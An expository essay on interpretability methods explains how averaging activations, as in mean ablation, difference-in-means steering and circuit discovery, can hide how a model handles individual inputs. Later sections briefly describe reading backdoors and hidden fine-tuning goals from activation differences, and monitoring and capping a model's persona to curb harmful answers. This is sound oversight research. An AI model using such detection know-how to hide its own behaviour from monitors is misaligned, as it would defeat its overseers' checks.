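# What averaged activations hide about how a model handles individual inputs

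## What is averaged, and what an average discards

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a language model's outputs by examining the computations inside it. Those computations produce too many numbers to read one by one. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron values in the large model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers therefore summarise the values, usually by taking a mean over many prompts. A mean can bring out a pattern that the quirks of single prompts obscure, but it can also hide large differences in how the model handles those prompts. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and how much it matters.

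### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Researchers call these parts *components*. Every component reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, the model turns that vector into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position for one input.

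A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. They often build one by taking the mean activation over prompts that show some behaviour and subtracting the mean over prompts that lack it. The mean activation of a group is its *centroid*, and the difference between the two centroids is a *difference-in-means vector*. The two centroids usually share a large component unrelated to the behaviour, and the subtraction removes it.

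*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "centroid" to mean the row-sum of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of its outputs' derivatives with respect to its inputs) at one input. This centroid describes how the network responds around that input and is not the mean of a group.

### The indirect object task and its two name orders

Much of the evidence on how models carry out a task comes from one small exercise, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". John, who appears twice, is the subject (S), and Mary is the indirect object (IO). Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random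 names, places and objects, and scored the model by its *logit difference*, the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. Across 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the IO name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

The names can come in two orders, labeled with A for the indirect object and B for the subject. The prompt above is an ABBA prompt because its names run Mary, John, John, and then the answer, Mary. In a BABA prompt the first two names are swapped, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the answer is still Mary. Datasets normally contain both orders. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a paper on methods for finding circuits, defines IOI as an equal mix of the two, so its IOI results pool them.

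The order of the names affects the computation inside GPT-2 small, even though it is trivial to an English speaker. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads that together roughly detect which name occurs twice, rule it out, and copy the other one to the output. The heads that rule out the repeated name (S-inhibition heads) pass on two signals, one for which name it is and one for where it first appeared. In one experiment, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from the same sentence in the other name order, so that the name signal was right and the position signal wrong. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average.

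Wang and colleagues summarise this and related experiments with the approximation 2.31P + 0.99T. P is +1 for a correct position signal and −1 for an inverted one. T takes the same values for the name signal, and is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal that helps on an ABBA prompt therefore hurts on a BABA prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues later traced GPT-2 small's computation one prompt at a time in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), and the traces fell into one ABBA cluster and one BABA cluster.

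### Circuits and how researchers test them

The 26 heads are an example of a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. The *mechanism* itself is the sequence of internal computations by which the model gets from input to output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define "circuit" operationally as any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial part of the model's performance, and point out that the circuit found depends on the method used to find it.

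Researchers test whether a component matters by *ablating* it, which means replacing its activation and observing how the output changes. The easiest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a fixed offset. They preferred mean ablation, which uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's activation from one other prompt.

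Mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference set and preserves the information that stays constant, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the ablation removes. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over those prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice.

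Activation patching measures the effect of a single component in three runs. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and stores the activations, runs it again on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer, and then repeats one of these runs with the component's activation replaced by its value from the other. The resulting change in the logit difference is the component's effect. Doing this for every component of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use an approximation called attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Kramár and colleagues' method scores all components on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. The result is an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much one component or connection contributed to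 the output on one input.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual route from scores to a circuit. Researchers score every connection on every example, average each connection's scores over the dataset, rank the connections, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally at least 80%. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Rai and colleagues compute it as

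faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with the circuit's components ablated too. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the ablated baseline. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison, the circuit's mean logit difference as a share of the model's, and got 87%.

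### Averaging over examples, positions and effects

An average of activations over examples is a vector that a researcher can put back into the model, as in steering and mean ablation. That vector may not match the activations from any real prompt. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists earlier objections to mean ablation: it can put the model into states outside its normal range, it can affect measured performance unpredictably, and it removes variation the model might depend on. The paper still uses mean ablation because patching between two prompts ignores whatever they have in common. In one of its tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, but mean ablation finds it.

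Results depend on which activations are averaged together and over how many examples. The same token position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each template, as does *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026). *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) averages over examples at each token position separately. Wang and colleagues had about seven examples per template, and when Miller and colleagues enlarged the set, the measured faithfulness of the same circuit rose steadily.

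Averaging over token positions combines values from different places in one prompt. Automatic methods commonly add up a connection's scores across all positions, which for prompts of equal length ranks connections exactly as a mean does. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested how much the ranking changes when positive and negative scores can cancel, using IOI in GPT-2 small. They compared a ranking by the sum of signed scores with a ranking by the sum of absolute values, which cannot cancel. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. Rankings by the same rule on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%, so sampling noise accounts for little of the gap.

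Haklay and colleagues found a loss of similar size from a different cause. A connection with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When they compared the top 1% of connections by summed absolute score with the top 1% by largest score in a prompt, 17.5% differed, against 3.6% in the control. Positions are easy to keep separate when all prompts have the same length and structure. For other datasets, they label spans of text by role and average within each role. For example, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject.

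Measured effects are averaged after the model has run. Because a transformer is not linear, this average can differ from the measured effect of an average. For example, under the function x², the inputs +1 and −1 have a mean output of 1, but their mean is 0, which gives an output of 0.

The same measurements can give different faithfulness scores depending on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentage on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, with a mean of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues average first, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also defines faithfulness as a ratio of dataset averages. When Miller and colleagues took the percentage per prompt and then averaged, the IOI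 circuit scored substantially higher. They also found higher scores on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, a difference that the pooled figure of 87% does not show.

### Cancellation, rarity and shrinkage

Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the logit difference on 70% of prompts and subtracts 1.5 on the other 30%. The mean effect is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.5 = +0.95, but no prompt changes by that amount. An intervention that adds 0.95 on every prompt has the same mean. If 43% of prompts benefited instead of 70%, the mean would be almost exactly zero, and the intervention would seem to have no effect even though it changes the logit difference by at least 1.5 on every prompt. In practice, steering vectors do push some inputs in the wrong direction.

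Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect, |E[I]|, where I is the effect on one pair of prompts and E is the mean over pairs. For their estimates they use E[|I|] instead, so that positive and negative estimates on different prompts cannot offset each other. In the example this gives 1.85. However, this average loses the sign of the effects, so an intervention that helps on 30% of prompts and harms on 70% could also give 1.85.

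Cancellation can also occur within a single prompt, because the attribution score for one prompt is already a sum over many paths. A component may affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly offset each other. Kramár and colleagues found that a small error in the approximation can then shrink the estimated effect to a tiny fraction of the true one. To address this, they recompute the score with the gradient through each layer set to zero in turn and average the absolute values.

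Rare effects shrink without any cancellation. Take a component with an effect of 5 on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. Its mean effect is 0.05. A component with a constant effect of 0.2 ranks above it by a factor of four, and a method that keeps only top-ranked components may well drop the rare one. Absolute values do not help here, since all the effects are positive. Nor is 1% an outlandish share. The IOI dataset in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* contains 60,000 prompts, and the model picks the wrong name on 640 of them, just over 1%. An average over that dataset is very nearly an average over the model's successes. (A small sample may also contain no rare prompts at all, in which case no statistic will help.)

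Activations are vectors, so they can cancel in direction as well as in sign. If half of a group's activations equal a vector +u and the other half equal −u, their mean is zero, but every activation is the length of u away from it. If every activation in a contrasting group is zero, the difference-in-means vector is also zero, even though no activation in one group resembles any in the other. A linear probe cannot fully separate the groups either, because zero lies on the line between +u and −u, so any hyperplane with both of them on one side has zero on that side too.

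The position signal in GPT-2 small nearly fits this case. If the logit difference depended linearly on the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, averaging those outputs over equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts would set P to zero in the approximation above, which is wrong for both orders.

A mean can be shorter than the vectors it averages even when they don't point in opposite directions. If n unit vectors are at right angles to one another, their sum has squared length n, so their mean has length √n / n, or 1/√n. With 100 such vectors, the mean is a tenth as long as each of them. Multiplying the mean by ten restores the length, but its cosine with any one of the vectors is still 0.1.

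This shrinkage is also the main argument for averaging. Suppose every activation is the sum of a part c that all examples share and an individual part of length 1, at right angles to c and to every other individual part. The mean over 100 examples is then c plus a remainder of length 0.1. Averaging has removed noise if the individual parts are accidents of wording, but if they are how the model handles each input, it has discarded that and kept only what the inputs have in common. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the mean alone is not evidence for either reading.

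### What the variance keeps

Some of the lost information survives in the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let a share p of the examples differ from the rest by an amount δ along some direction, and let the spread within each group be the same. The overall mean moves by pδ. The small group now lies (1−p)δ from the new mean and everyone else lies pδ from it, so the variance between the groups is

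p(1−p)²δ² + (1−p)p²δ² = p(1−p)δ²

The shift in the mean is proportional to δ, and the added variance is proportional to δ². For p = 0.01 and δ = 10, the mean moves by 0.1 and the variance rises by 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99. If the variance within each group is 1, the mean has moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is easy to overlook, while the variance has nearly doubled.

The same holds for measured effects. Here are the cancelling and the rare effect from above, each beside a constant effect for comparison:

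| Effect on the logit difference | Mean | Mean absolute effect | Standard deviation | Largest absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on 70% of prompts, −1.5 on 30% | 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.60 | 2 |
| +0.95 on every prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| +5 on 1% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5 |
| +0.2 on every prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The standard deviation separates each uneven effect from its constant neighbour. It works less well with real activations, for two reasons. First, the extra variance lies along one direction, and the researcher may not know which. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates. If each has a variance of 1, the rare group raises the total from 768 to 768.99, a change of about 0.1%, which is too small to notice. Second, different distributions can have the same variance. Two equal halves that lie 1.99 apart add 0.25 × 1.99² = 0.99 to the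 variance, as much as 1% of examples at a distance of 10. A histogram along the right direction distinguishes the two cases, because the equal halves form one broad hump, while the rare group appears as a few points far to one side of a narrow hump.

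## The view that averages capture what matters

A mean alone is not enough to tell whether the part of an activation specific to one input is noise or part of the model's mechanism. Researchers who average freely argue that the part shared across inputs is usually the useful one. They can compute it from a few dozen examples without training anything, and theorems connect it to what a linear predictor can learn from the activations. They have also used it to detect concepts, change a model's behaviour and work out what a model was fine-tuned on.

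### Building a difference-in-means vector

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for refusal. The researcher collects multiple-choice questions in which one answer refuses a request and the other complies, and turns each question into a pair of prompts. Both prompts contain the same question, but the positive one ends with the letter of the refusing answer and the negative one with the letter of the complying answer. The researcher then runs the model on every prompt, records the activation h at one layer, subtracts negative from positive within each pair, and averages over the N pairs:

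v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Since the two groups are the same size, this equals the positive centroid minus the negative centroid. To steer the model, the researcher adds αv to the activation at each generated token. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Im and Li steered Llama-7B-Chat at layer 13 and used a separate set of questions to choose α between 0.5 and 3.

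A simple additive model explains why this works. Write the two activations for question i as

h⁺ᵢ = c + tᵢ + b⁺ + e⁺ᵢ
h⁻ᵢ = c + tᵢ + b⁻ + e⁻ᵢ

Here c is an offset common to all activations, tᵢ comes from the question's topic and wording, b⁺ or b⁻ comes from the behaviour, and e is everything else. Subtracting within each pair removes c and tᵢ exactly. Averaging then shrinks what is left of e by a factor of roughly 1/√N, as calculated earlier, while b⁺ − b⁻ keeps its full length.

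Only incidental variation cancels in this way. If the refusing answer were always option A, the difference between the letters A and B would become part of the "refusal" vector. The additive model also assumes that refusal adds the same vector whatever the topic. If that vector varies by topic, v is an average over the topics in the dataset.

When matched pairs are not available, a common substitute is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour, as in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). If a share p of the dataset shows the behaviour, the result is (1 − p) times the ordinary difference in means, so the vector is shorter but points the same way. Without pairs, topic no longer cancels exactly, so the researcher has to rely on both groups covering similar topics.

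Im and Li also prove that the mean of differences is the best single vector in one specific sense. Let d be the difference h⁺ − h⁻ for a random pair and m its mean. The average squared distance between the steered negative activation and its positive partner splits into two terms:

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

The first term is the variance of the differences, which does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v = m. If the differences cancel, as +u and −u did earlier, the best single vector is zero. Im and Li accept that the vector minimises the average error but comes with no guarantee for every individual sample.

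In Im and Li's experiments, the mean of differences nevertheless beat three alternatives. Two used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and one used the weights of a trained classifier. Im and Li tested seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and counted how often the steered model chose the answer that showed the behaviour. The mean of differences scored highest on all seven, averaging 75%, against 57% for the classifier and 53% for each PCA method. The PCA methods did badly because the direction of greatest variation was often not the direction that separated the two answers.

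### Equal centroids and linear predictors

A linear predictor, such as a linear probe, multiplies an activation by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that, for convex losses, centroids determine whether such a predictor can learn anything about a set of classes. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for any weighted average of two predictions is never more than the same weighted average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is convex.

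By the theorem, all classes have the same centroid if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A constant predictor ignores the activation and always gives the same output.

The first direction follows from Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the outputs is at least the output at the average. Let X be the activation, Z its class, WX + b any linear predictor, L a convex loss and μ the centroid that all classes share. Within class z,

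E[L(WX + b, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[WX + b | Z = z], z) = L(Wμ + b, z)

The inequality is Jensen's, and the equality holds because the predictor is linear and the class has centroid μ. Averaging over the classes gives

E[L(WX + b, Z)] ≥ E[L(Wμ + b, Z)]

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs Wμ + b for every activation. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well, which proves the claim.

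The converse also holds for two classes with cross-entropy loss. The best constant predictor assigns class 1 a probability equal to its base rate p. At that predictor, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ, where δ is the centroid of class 1 minus the centroid of class 0. If δ is not zero, a small step along δ lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant. A probe that starts at the best constant predictor therefore takes its first training step exactly along the difference in means.

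The research group EleutherAI applies similar reasoning to steering. A researcher's labels for truth may contain errors, and the model may represent something that only correlates with truth. Suppose the model's own version of the concept is a linear readout β·x + α, with β unknown, that predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant does. Then β·δ must be positive, where δ is the difference in means, so adding δ moves the readout the right way. For any direction that is not a multiple of δ, some readout that meets the same condition would move the wrong way. The difference in means is thus the safest direction for a researcher who does not know β. Because the readout is linear, adding aδ changes it by the same amount, aβ·δ, on every input.

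### Where equal centroids mislead

These guarantees fail when the model's computation is not linear. Let class A consist of activations at u = (1, 0) and −u = (−1, 0), and class B of activations at v = (0, 1) and −v = (0, −1), with all four points equally common. Both centroids are zero, so by the theorem the best linear predictor under cross-entropy gives every point a 50% chance of belonging to A. Yet the rule "A if |x₁| > |x₂|" classifies every point correctly.

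An MLP block could compute this rule. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so two of them can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Four are enough to compute |x₁| − |x₂|. A later layer could therefore use a distinction that does not appear in the centroids.

The restriction to convex losses also matters, because accuracy is not a convex loss, and the linear rule "A if x₁ > ½" gets three of the four points right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose positives score +1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise, while every negative scores 0. Both groups have a mean of zero, but the AUROC is 0.75. So a zero difference in means is weak evidence that the model lacks a distinction,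 though a non-zero difference guarantees that a linear predictor can detect at least part of it.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the method works on real concepts, which theorems don't settle. It used 500 concepts per layer, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from short descriptions that an automated pipeline had written for sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

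For each concept, another language model wrote 72 training responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses without it. The detection test added harder negatives, such as responses that used a related word in a different sense. To detect a concept with a difference-in-means vector, Wu and colleagues took the dot product of the vector with each token's activation and pooled the results into one score for the passage.

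To test steering, they added each method's direction to the activations while the model answered general instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a failure on any one lowers it sharply. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half for scoring.

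LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. ReFT-r1, a method from Wu and colleagues, trains one direction jointly for detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
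| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

On detection, the difference in means matched the best trained methods, since the gaps between the top three were not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues' version of PCA subtracts the mean of the positive examples and then finds the direction of greatest variation among them, so it relies on what averaging removes. Its lower score suggests that the largest variation among examples of a concept mostly concerns something other than the concept.

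A classifier that only counts words in the text, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. This weakens the case for averages, because it shows that high detection scores on these passages are possible without learning much about the model. The activations helped more when positives were scarce. With about 1% positives, the difference in means at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for word counts.

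The difference in means was much weaker at steering, scoring 0.239 against 0.894 for asking the model to include the concept. It beat the label-chosen SAE features in only 58.7% of comparisons. But it steered more than twice as well as the linear probe, even though the two had detected concepts equally well, so a direction that classifies examples accurately can still steer poorly.

The low steering score does not by itself count against using one vector for all inputs, because ReFT-r1 also adds a single fixed direction at test time and scored more than twice as high. At least part of the shortfall comes from the direction that averaging finds. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar result on AxBench's concepts in Gemma-2-2B, where a trained "shift adapter" scored 0.867 and LoRA scored 0.914.

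The comparison with SAEs has also become less clear. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled SAE features in Gemma-2-9B by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. The best-matched features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though generally less well than prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so some of the improvement may come from simpler concepts. Even so, AxBench's ranking of averages above SAEs on steering seems to depend partly on how researchers choose and label the features.

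### What averaging found in fine-tuned models

The best evidence that averages can reveal something hard to find otherwise comes from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some were trained on false facts about cake baking or other subjects, some on bad medical or financial advice, and one on number sequences alone, from which it acquired a preference for cats.

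Minder and colleagues ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the texts. They read each average by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name a token similar to the inserted activation. For the cat-loving model, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. Adding the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations also made it write text resembling its training data.

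They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five chances to question the models, the agent found the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models found it for 39%, even with 50 chances. This comparison measures how much the averaged differences add to conversation, but it does not test how much a difference from a single text would have revealed.

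Minder and colleagues also tested whether the models used the averaged direction, by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along it with the original model's. In all three models they tested, this made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse, much worse than the same replacement along differences between randomly chosen activations. In two of the three, predictions on unrelated text improved. They attribute this to the fine-tuning examples all sharing a topic, which lets the model lower its loss by adding a constant that represents the topic everywhere. Averaging works well here because training created a constant component.

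The trace weakened when the training data were more varied. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may not represent models with ordinary training well. For the same reason, they may be poor evidence for averaging in general.

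Several papers from 2026 build on this work. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applies it to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The paper reads the averaged difference directly and also multiplies it by a matrix that estimates how a shift at that layer would change the final residual stream. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* turns activation differences into sentences. For most models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the sentences named the word. *Diff Mining* applies the idea to outputs. It combines the differences between the two models' logits over many contexts into a ranked list of tokens.

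### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) apply the same construction to character traits. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method generates a vector automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. It collects one group of responses from prompts that encourage the trait and another from prompts that suppress it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) adds that the protocol keeps only coherent pairs of responses that differ in the trait as intended. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident, and it can also be used to monitor the trait.

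*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows how researchers use such a vector, computed from many responses, to measure a trait in each response separately. They average the response's activations over its tokens and take the dot product with the persona vector. A higher result means more of the trait. They can then add the vector during generation and check whether the model's decisions change, such as how much money it shares in a game.

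Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this approach from single traits to whole characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate, and asked 240 questions with each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. For each role, they discarded the responses that did not fit it and averaged the activations over all tokens in the remaining responses. Because the questions were the same for every role, their content should contribute about equally to each average.

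Lu and colleagues then applied PCA to these averages in three models. The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and it ordered the roles very similarly in every pair of models, with correlations above 0.92. They defined the Assistant Axis as the model's mean activation in its default persona minus its mean activation over the roles it fully played. This axis pointed in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer.

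The position of a model's first reply along this average direction helped predict how often the model answered a later harmful request, though the correlation was only moderate (r between 0.39 and 0.52). One reason is that roles about equally far from the Assistant can behave differently. "Angel" and "demon" are one such pair, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to control two of the models. They set a minimum value τ for the position along it. If an activation h fell below τ, they moved it up to τ, and otherwise they left it alone. With v as the axis at unit length, the rule is

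h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With the best settings, this correction reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The direction is an average, but the size of the correction depends on the input.

### Does success on a dataset explain each input?

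Critics object that good results on a labelled dataset do not show how the model processes each input. Two inputs can have the same value along a difference-in-means vector for different reasons. A model might recognise a city from its name in one prompt and infer it from a landmark in another, with both computations adding the same vector. A researcher who looks only at that direction cannot tell them apart. The AxBench word-count result shows that a detection score can reveal little about the model. Steering results have a related weakness. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a neural network for particle physics, points out that a difference in means optimises only the mean response, so individual pairs can respond strongly in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

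Defenders can reply that their claim is narrower. Someone who monitors a model for a trait needs a measurement that works across many inputs, not a separate account of how the trait arose in each. This claim can be tested by measuring individual inputs that weren't used to compute the average. Some of the evidence for it is causal, since Minder and colleagues changed what models did by removing an averaged direction, and Lu and colleagues did so by limiting one. EleutherAI adds that difference-in-means directions have identified concepts unusually reliably in data unlike the examples used to compute them, although it has no theoretical explanation for this.

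The reply is convincing for detection and for effects on a group of inputs. It does not establish that the inputs share a mechanism, and for steering it depends on how close to linear the model is. If later layers read the concept linearly, adding a vector would change that readout by the same amount on every input. When a steering vector pushes some inputs the wrong way, that is evidence that a linear account leaves out something the model uses, at least for those inputs.

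## The view that examples should be grouped before averaging

Some researchers accept that averages are useful but object to taking them over a whole dataset. A mean removes noise when the model handles all the examples in the same way, but when it handles them differently, the mean combines mechanisms that may never run on the same input. These researchers would first sort the examples by mechanism and then average within each group. Rai and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach in their work on circuits, and others have applied it to steering vectors.

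The usual ranking of connections by average attribution score includes no check that the model treats the examples alike, as Rai and colleagues point out, and it yields a single circuit even if the model does not. Suppose the dataset contains several groups of examples. Let pₖ be group k's share and s̄ₖ(e) the mean score of connection e within it. The overall mean is

s̄(e) = Σₖ pₖ s̄ₖ(e)

A connection that only group k uses therefore keeps a share pₖ of its score. In an equal mixture of two groups, every connection that only one group uses loses half its score. Because these scores all shrink by the same proportion, the strongest connections from both groups can still reach the top of the ranking and end up in one circuit.

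### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues checked this by building datasets from two unrelated tasks. Besides IOI, they used addition ("10 + 50 ="), sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt says what is in each of several boxes and then asks about one. For example, it might put a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and end with the unfinished sentence "Box D contains the". For each pair of tasks, they found one circuit from 600 examples of the first task, one from 600 of the second, and one from 600 examples split equally. They kept the top 5% of connections each time and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

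| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding are each nearly useless on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on both tasks as the dedicated circuits do. Its faithfulness doesn't show that it covers two mechanisms, but its connections do. Of these, 28% appear in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither, so averaging mostly combined pieces of two circuits.

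All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's connections, yet it is just as faithful on addition. Many of the addition circuit's connections were evidently unnecessary, which left room for a second task. A budget much smaller than 5% might have left less room.

The result also depends on how researchers compute the scores. Rai and colleagues mainly used EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that combines gradients from several points between the corrupted and the clean activations. With EAP-IG, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. With plain attribution patching, two of nine combinations did not fit this pattern. One was addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore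 claim only that circuit discovery can merge mechanisms, and that researchers cannot tell from faithfulness when it has.

The mixed circuit is still a correct list of what the model needs for that dataset, and for some purposes a list is enough. But researchers usually interpret a circuit as an algorithm, and here they would be looking for one sequence of steps in connections that carry out two different sequences.

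### Variants of a single task

A researcher studying addition wouldn't add questions about boxes to the dataset, so it matters more whether examples of one task can differ in the same way. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some IOI prompts had three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. Entity-binding prompts listed two to eight boxes, or asked about a different position in a list of eight. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on variants that differed from the original in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

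A circuit from variant i fails to transfer to variant j if it is less faithful on j's prompts than j's own circuit, by more than chance would explain. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts twice, recorded the difference between the two faithfulness scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. They took the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor, which had a median of 5.6 percentage points.

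| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

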